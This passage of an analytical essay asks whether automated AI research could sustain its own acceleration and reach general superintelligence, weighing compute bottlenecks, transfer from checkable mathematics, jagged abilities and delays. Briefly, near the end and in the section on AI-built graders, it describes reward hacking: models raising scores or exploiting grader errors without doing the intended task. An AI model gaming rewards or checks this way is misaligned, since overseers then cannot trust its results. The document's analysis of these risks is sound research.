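While people still do much of the research, doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort, so r above 1 is not enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as acceleration that would continue without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute.

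They take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

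The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, a fourfold gain is two doublings of research effort over 16 points, or about 9% per point. Each doubling of efficiency then leads to only about 0.56 of a doubling in research effort.

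A loop of this strength could speed up progress a good deal, but the speed-up would level off. One doubling of efficiency would lead to another 0.56 of a doubling, which would lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. In the long run, efficiency would grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would from the growth in people and chips alone. The doubling in pace that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

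These numbers are uncertain enough to reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5 times for pre-training small models to 10 times for all of training. If the right figure is 10 and research effort triples, r is about 2.1 instead of 1. On the other hand, the fourfold figure describes people's own work, and research also depends on compute for experiments. The table shows the strength of the loop under different assumptions, including the tenfold uplift Cotra estimated for October. Progress sustains its own acceleration only where the loop's strength is above 1.

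| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Weight of labour in research | If r = 1 | If r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 times | Half | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 10 times | All | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 10 times | Half | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The rows with half the weight are more realistic, since experiments use a large share of AI companies' compute. The tenfold rows are probably too high, because Anthropic's internal models in October had presumably gained more than 16 points. But averaging over 16 points also hides any recent rise in the effect of each point. If the uplift went from 2 to 4 times in the last four points, each of those points raised it by about 19%, more than double the average. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

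Their value of r also comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the method that gave a result three times too high for Stockfish. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, r is lower than estimates from the older data. Outsiders can't check, because companies don't publish how fast their methods are improving or how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents.

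### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models already help improve their successors but doesn't expect this to cause runaway progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, he argues that a runaway loop would need models that keep producing better models, gains that grow with each generation, and no added friction. He expects friction to grow as agents and compute are added, so he thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

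Part of the friction arises because only narrow work can be automated. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

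Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. People inside each company also compete for chips, and managers are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of them to AI. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but one that better models won't remove.

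The equation already accounts for much of this friction. Agents that repeat one another's work lower λ, and if λ is 0.3, ten times as many agents only double the rate of progress. Progress would still accelerate if β were 0.2, because r would be 1.5. Human researchers also duplicate work, argue over resources and struggle with complexity, and estimates of r from past research include those losses. To show that the loop will stop accelerating progress, Lambert would need evidence that AI research loses more to friction than human research has. There is some evidence of this. In Kanke's test of research ideas, the four larger models all began with the same experiment on one paper.

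His point about narrow work is harder to fit into the equation. Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow work could produce a "growth spurt" instead of a lasting acceleration. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly stages of training, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage. Some kinds of software also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

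A reader of the essay asked whether the friction is permanent or only the current bottleneck. At least one part of it has eased since March. By the middle of the year, agents at Anthropic were delegating hours of work to other agents, so the number of tasks one person can think of matters less than it did. But people still choose the research directions, and agents directed by a similar agent may be even less varied than those directed by a person.

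Another reader replied that newer models will be much better at creating their own training data, especially in mathematics and programming, and that this will outweigh the growing complexity. The argument is plausible for those two subjects, where software can check the answers. It is weaker for the work Lambert had in mind, because companies have no automatic way to determine which of many competing improvements will make a better all-round model.

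Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The rating scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Similarly, each additional point on the ECI corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute. A straight line on the ECI would therefore fit Lambert's forecast even though effective compute was growing exponentially.

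On that scale, Google DeepMind's steady index supports Lambert and Anthropic's doubled pace counts against him, though he expected a huge step in 2026. A better test will be whether Anthropic's pace rises again from its new level by more than its growing supply of people and chips can explain. Ord warns that even then, returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually run away.

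Experiments could measure the loop more directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets to see how much their discoveries depend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, with AI agents replacing some of the people to reduce the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

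## Whether computing power limits the loop

The equation for r treats research effort as a single quantity, but research requires both labour and computing power. Better models can multiply a company's labour without adding any computing power. The second half of premise 5 therefore depends on how much more a company could discover with far more researchers and the same computing power.

### Why research needs chips

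Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change will improve a model, so they have to train a model with the change to find out. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that used a shared computing cluster to search for better network designs. Training took minutes to days, and waiting for a free processor was often the longest step. The agent took less than a minute to edit the code and a few seconds to interpret a result, so thinking ten times as fast would have saved only about a minute per experiment.

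Tests also cost more as models grow. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports that most public demonstrations of automated AI research use models with about 124 million parameters. An agent can retry a failed run on a model that small at little expense, but a single run with 30 billion parameters can occupy expensive chips for weeks. Experiments already take most of the compute that companies spend on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

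Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The main conclusion was that even with 900 times the labour, compute for experiments would probably limit progress.

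Extra researchers can't speed up a long training run either, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Frontier runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A company can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, though nobody knows how far that can go. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the limits on dividing research among many workers as a separate source of delay that would remain even if chips were plentiful.

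### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If labour L and compute C have equal weight, research effort R is:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

L, C and R are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker.

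With C fixed at 1 and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 2L / (L + 1), which approaches 2 as L grows but never reaches it. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(L × C), the assumption behind Cotra's estimate of labour uplift. The table includes the 900-fold increase from the Forethought interviews.

| Labour, compared with today | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
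| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 times | Just under 2 | 30 | 240 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity also affects how large r has to be for progress to accelerate after full automation. If the elasticity is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, and labour and computing power have equal weights, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 41%, so r has to exceed 2. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software, and only SAT solvers had a central estimate above 2. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually ends the acceleration, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves.

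Compute may not become the limit for a long time. Unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, but by up to 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. At 0.8, a hundredfold increase in labour still multiplies research effort by 5.3, more than half of what it would at an elasticity of 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists have found for inputs in other fields. He thinks there is a good chance that compute would not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages.

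### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, to see how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their main estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily and that the supply of chips would not limit the loop.

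Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of frontier models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, each one needs more compute as models grow. They therefore replaced the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

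A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per employee. Since 100 is 10², the elasticity is 2, and the company seems to have switched readily to the cheaper input. But suppose its largest training run also grew 100-fold. Each employee can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. Because the number of experiments per employee hasn't changed despite the higher price, the elasticity measured this way is 0, which suggests that labour can't replace experiments.

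The data don't show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, but estimating the second version requires observing that number. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated, and a different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

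The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Chan and colleagues, a group including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider the evidence mixed. They conclude that if experiments do have to grow in proportion, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Compute may limit what there is to discover, as well as how fast researchers can discover it. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by removing them from small models one at a time. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding estimates from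 other research for better data and other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that save more compute the more a company uses. The largest was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network design. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the results are extrapolated to the compute of 2023's frontier models, switching from the LSTM to even an early Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, cuts it by another factor of 3.7.

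By this reconstruction, all the inventions together made training 3,360 times as efficient, or nearly 12 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for a little over 10 of those doublings, about 88%. A company that had stayed at 2012 levels of computing power would have missed most of the gain, and might not have noticed, because scale-dependent methods can look unimpressive in small tests.

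The 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the model in *No Second Run*. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling between the LSTM and the Transformer by 25% in either direction. But most of the effect comes from one 2017 invention, the Transformer, and the study covers only the period before reasoning models.

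Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what scale dependence could mean. In their example, a model's capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles the capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for Gundlach's finding. Companies knew that their chip supply would grow, so they had reason to look for methods that worked best at large scale. A company with a fixed supply would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but no frontier company has had to work with a fixed supply.

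### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers can save compute by running smaller experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that the regular relationship between a model's size and its performance extends to very small models, but only when researchers have tuned each one thoroughly. Small experiments can already help compare changes to a model's design, but they are much less useful for choosing training data and have limited ability to predict how well a large model will perform. The weakness with training data is serious if most algorithmic progress has come from better data, as one researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues argues.

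Small experiments also have to become more informative as the main training run grows. Suppose a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size of its main run. If the main run grows tenfold, each experiment grows tenfold too. To keep compute from becoming a limit, AI researchers would have to learn to predict the same results from experiments a ten-thousandth of the size of the larger run.

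A company can also have its AI think longer before each experiment. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.0 found larger compute multipliers when it had more tokens for reasoning. At the highest setting, it often made a numerical prediction before running an experiment and listed the conditions for stopping it early. This suggests that reasoning can partly replace experiments, although reasoning also uses chips.

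METR found a much lower limit on what agents gain from more spending. It had an agent speed up the training of a small language model and compared the cost with that of human contributors, who need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agent's early gains were cheap but levelled off after a few thousand dollars of model use and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that running more agents adds little at present, though the result comes from a single run.

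Current agents may be limited more by the quality of their ideas than by computing power. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research projects on much faster chips, three times each. The average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study attributes the result to poor experimental design by the agents. Compute would matter more if agents became better researchers. Similarly, OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" at its own laboratory and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

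More efficient software is the most disputed way round the limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens better algorithms to having more chips, since the same hardware can do more. Suppose a company has enough chips for 10 full-size experiments a year, and a new method halves the compute needed for a given result. The company can now run 20 experiments a year at the level of the old frontier model. But if it also uses the method to train a better frontier model on the same number of chips, and only experiments at that new level are informative, it can still run only 10. Efficiency gets round the limit only if researchers can learn from models that are no longer at the frontier.

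All these arguments extrapolate far beyond the data. No company has had 900 times the labour with the same chips, and the elasticity may not stay constant over such a range. In support of large speed-ups, Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. But that would happen even if chips severely limited progress. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by 82%, while multiplying labour by ten raises research effort by only 82%.

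### Chips for the AI researchers

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and it counts chips that now serve customers. A company could therefore have millions of automated researchers long before it had enough chips for their experiments.

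*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the separate problem of whether the workforce then grows fast enough, with fixed numbers of chips and people. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if it only becomes able to do more kinds of research task, the same chips have to cover more work. A software intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

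The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments and training, and including either as a bottleneck would lower the 49% figure. Tadepalli finds that better data on how fast efficiency is improving would narrow the uncertainty most.

### How quickly the supply can grow

In practice, the stock of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from the first half of 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was increasing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months.

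The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing faster than the chip supply. It has increased about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued while total computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the largest run's share of that capacity would increase by about half every year (5 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 1.5), and faster if chip growth slowed. Growth in training compute must therefore slow at some point, unless chip production speeds up.

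Growth in chips raises the cap on research effort but may not produce a lasting acceleration. If labour becomes practically unlimited and the elasticity is 0.5, research effort doubles and then grows only as fast as compute. If the company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and r is 1, growth in software efficiency also settles at about 3.3-fold a year, close to the recent rate of about threefold.

For the loop to keep accelerating, better AI would have to increase the supply of chips. It could do this in several ways, some of which would take much longer than others. The times below are rough estimates of how long the work takes people today.

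| How better AI could add compute | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Higher sales pay for more existing chips | Months for one company |
| A better chip design | Two to three years from the start of design to volume production |
| A new factory for advanced chips | Three to five years |
| A new data centre and its electricity | One to several years, often depending on the grid connection |

A company with rising sales can get more chips almost at once by outbidding its rivals, but until factories can make more, this only moves chips from one company to another. Chip design is the step most likely to speed up, since most of the work happens on computers and AI already helps with it. But even a chip designed instantly would have to be manufactured and tested, and processing a single batch of advanced chips takes months.

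Chip production would respond more slowly because new factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A factory also needs specialised machines from other companies. AI could shorten construction by planning it better and eventually by controlling robots, but factories would first have to be built to make those robots.

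Supplying data centres with electricity requires power stations, transmission lines and permission to connect to the grid. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing and grid expansion among the constraints that could stall progress, though it considers a stall unlikely. Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, but the turbines they need are in short supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

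These slower loops could still matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough can in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But at today's construction speeds, each round that needed a new chip factory would take years.

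## Whether automated AI research leads to general superintelligence

More chips would let the loop run for longer, but they don't determine what kind of AI it produces. Premise 6 of the bootstrap argument is that this AI's abilities extend far beyond AI research.

Automated AI research may not lead to general superintelligence, because agents improve fastest at tasks where software can score their attempts. Chess programs have been far better than the best humans for about twenty years without becoming useful for anything else. A language model starts out much broader than a chess program, so its gains from checkable work may carry over to work such as negotiating a treaty or running a hospital, but it is unclear how much.

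### Three routes beyond checkable work

The simplest possibility is that skills learned from coding transfer to other fields. A model trained on code may learn to split a problem into parts, try the most likely explanation first and look for evidence that it is wrong. If the model applies these habits to a legal dispute, training on code has made it better at legal work. Anthropic expects the skills of a fully automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science. This requires training to produce general habits, not just tricks that work on tasks with tests.

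Automated researchers could also invent better training methods. Today's reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts and a quick score for each, whereas a person can become a good trial lawyer after perhaps a few hundred cases, without replaying any of them. If automated researchers found a method that let a model learn as much from as few cases, they could train an excellent lawyer without being good at law themselves. This would work only if such a method exists and the researchers can recognise it. To tell whether one method produces better lawyers than another, they need a trustworthy measure of how good a lawyer is.

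The third possible route is for AI to build that measure itself. For example, developers could give a model the briefs from 10,000 old court cases, hide the rulings and reward it for predicting who won. Once it predicts well, it can grade new briefs. But if the grader is wrong about 20% of rulings, a model trained on its grades for long enough may learn to write briefs that exploit its mistakes. So far AI has shown little skill at designing tests, judging by the evaluations that METR asked models to write.

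### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence of transfer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presents an AI proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. A month later, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

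On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the VP≠VNP conjecture, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered the conjecture a warm-up for the P≠NP problem since the late 1970s.

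The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. Dozens of them compiled the code. They used two separate tools to confirm that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis and ran the exported proof through several independent checkers, so they could certify it before anyone had understood it.

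These results show that one system can do well in fields that have little in common except that their answers are proofs. The October papers cover most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. The ability also does not require a specialised system. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an earlier result, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics.

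All of this is transfer from one checkable problem to another, and it shows how much checking helps. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them. A failed proof wastes little more than computing time if a checker or an expert can reject it. If a model wrote 4,000 business strategies and 372 were brilliant, the company would still have to find out which ones. Even mathematics isn't perfectly checkable in practice. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate, and within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

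One paper from the October release shows the difference between work that a computer can check, such as whether a proof is valid, and work that only readers can judge, such as whether an explanation is clear. The paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz found that the proof uses a completely new construction, but called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". This was one expert's reaction on the first night, and OpenAI may not have tried hard to make the paper readable.

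People also contributed different amounts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises *Quanta Magazine*'s comparison of OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with the Riemann proof, which took months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. The single-prompt results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone than the Riemann proof, which is evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together.

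In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Some AI research fits this description well, such as speeding up training code. But it may take months to establish whether a change improves a frontier model, and no proof checker can settle it. Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument would show that the loop is stronger, not that it is broader, so it supports premise 5 more than premise 6.

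### Jagged abilities

Researchers call a profile like this, with great strengths beside surprising weaknesses, jagged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, all at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to measure it. They express a model's result on each task as a distance from the human average, and then calculate how widely those distances vary:

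z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

jaggedness index = standard deviation of the model's z-scores

A z-score of 2 means the model is two standard deviations above the average person in the comparison group. Scores are capped at 3 and -3. An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people at everything. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

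| Model | z-score, mathematics | z-score, visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved most where it had been weakest. But the example is too small to establish a trend, and the competition was nearly too easy to show one. It has 15 questions, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.5. The older model had so little room to improve in mathematics that almost any progress on the puzzles would have made the profile less jagged. The cap on scores causes a similar problem, because it hides any improvement beyond 3.

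Premise 6 depends less on the index than on the model's lowest scores, which Morris and colleagues call the floor. An AI could be jagged and still superintelligent if it were much better than the best lawyers and vastly better than the best mathematicians. There is little good evidence on how fast the floor is rising. METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic's doubled pace to well-specified tasks, but the weaknesses that matter most here are in poorly specified ones.

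Some weaknesses may persist for a long time. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a 2025 talk, gives several reasons besides the difficulty of checking answers:

- **Missing context.** A colleague of Toner's manages research money at Georgetown University. The job involves several awkward websites, guidance that is partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Almost none of this is in a form that someone could paste into a model.
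- **Adversaries.** A scientist's assistant works with people who want it to succeed. A military system faces opponents who are trying to mislead it.
- **Physical work.** Some laboratories already run themselves, but others depend on people who build a part, find that it doesn't quite fit and build another.

People often reply that once AI can automate AI research, it can do whatever research is needed to remove these weaknesses. Toner leaves this possibility open, saying that uneven progress is compatible with AI eventually beating humans at most or all things. Morris and colleagues also allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked, though they expect jaggedness to last.

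How good the reply is depends on why a model is bad at a task. If nobody has built training exercises for the task, automated researchers could build them. But they can't use research on neural networks to find out which Georgetown official grants exceptions. A new employee wouldn't know that either, but would learn it within weeks by asking. An AI that learned on the job as quickly as a person could do the same, and could share what it learned with every other copy. Much of the dispute about premise 6 is therefore about whether automated researchers can find a way for models to learn quickly from a few messy experiences.

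### Whether language models are the wrong foundation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that language models can reach general superintelligence. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people know, and that children learn how the world behaves largely by watching it. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. He wants to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

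LeCun has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with this probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of being right. This formula leaves out error correction. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being valid. But an agent that works with a proof checker can find a faulty line and replace it, so its errors don't have to accumulate. This objection to the formula is much weaker for a business plan, where a mistake may show up years later or never.

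If LeCun is right, improving language models won't produce superintelligence, but another approach still might, and he expects that one eventually will. Automated researchers might find that approach, since nothing restricts them to improving language models. But they would have to abandon an approach that was still raising scores, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were poor at changing direction even when their approach was failing.

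François Chollet, who created the visual puzzles in Google DeepMind's example, made a broader objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular environment, so no mind is intelligent in general. He asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Chollet also argued that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and other people, so a cleverer brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more and could not design a better brain alone.

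This is a good argument against a single machine that becomes superintelligent by thinking. It is less convincing against a company with thousands of agents, which already use the books and tools of human civilisation and can add to them. An AI would also count as superintelligent if it outdid people at virtually all human intellectual work, even if it couldn't function in every possible environment. The strongest form of Chollet's argument implies that skill gained in one field will be of little use in another, and the breadth of the October mathematics results is evidence against that. But a courtroom differs from number theory much more than two areas of mathematics differ from each other, so skill might still not transfer between fields that far apart, which is the kind of transfer premise 6 most depends on.

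### Knowledge and change that take time

Some things would take a superintelligence years to find out. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen sooner. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a company can run 100 trials at once, but three rounds that each build on the last still take 15 years. AI can help by choosing better drugs to test. Raising the share that work from one in ten to one in two would cut the average number of trials per success from ten to two, but each trial would still take five years.

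Markets and institutions add a further difficulty because they change in response to what people do. A trading strategy may stop working once rivals copy it, and a government that passes a law can't observe what would have happened without it.

Delays like these mostly postpone the effects of superintelligence and don't rule it out, because the definition compares AI with the best humans, who don't know a new drug's long-term effects either. Delays are a more serious obstacle where good judgement itself comes from long experience, as it may in diplomacy or management. An AI could then fall short of experienced people until it had gained experience of its own. It might do so faster than any person, since copies in 1,000 hospitals would collect 1,000 years of experience in a single year. But all that experience would come from the same year, so it wouldn't show how a decision turned out a decade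 later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general account of delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world around it, and that power depends on what people let it control. They also distinguish inventing a method from diffusion, in which organisations slowly adopt it and change how they work. They cite electric power, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, partly because factories had to reorganise around it.

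The mathematics results are a good example of AI's capabilities advancing faster than their practical effects. One of OpenAI's October papers shows how to multiply two n-digit whole numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, a barrier that Aaronson dates to the 1960s. The new method replaces log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. For numbers with a billion digits, that would save less than a trillionth of the steps, even if the method had no extra overhead. Kovac says in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical uses of the Navier–Stokes proof may also be years away, if they come at all.

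Slow adoption of AI would not stop a company from building a superintelligence and running it on its own computers. It could slow the company down, though, because automated AI research needs money and chips, and both depend on customers finding uses for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim that does count against superintelligence itself. They think chance limits what anyone can achieve in some fields, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If many fields are like this, no AI could be far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, however long the loop ran. If only a few are, an AI could match people in those and surpass them everywhere else. Forecasting is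 easier to test than persuasion, because elections have definite results. A lasting tie between AI and the best human teams would support their view, and an AI lead that grew with each new model would count against it.

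## Errors, review and safety as limits

Even an AI whose abilities extend far beyond AI research won't become a superintelligence if the loop stops too early. Premise 7 of the bootstrap argument is that neither errors nor deliberate restraint will stop the loop. By December 2026, each had interrupted work at a leading company, but only for weeks at a time. Errors could become more serious as AI does more of the research, because people will have less chance to catch them.

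### Raising the score without doing the task

A self-improving system needs a way to decide which changes to keep. If it uses a score, a change can raise the score without making the system better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this as reward hacking, or finding ways to get high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome.

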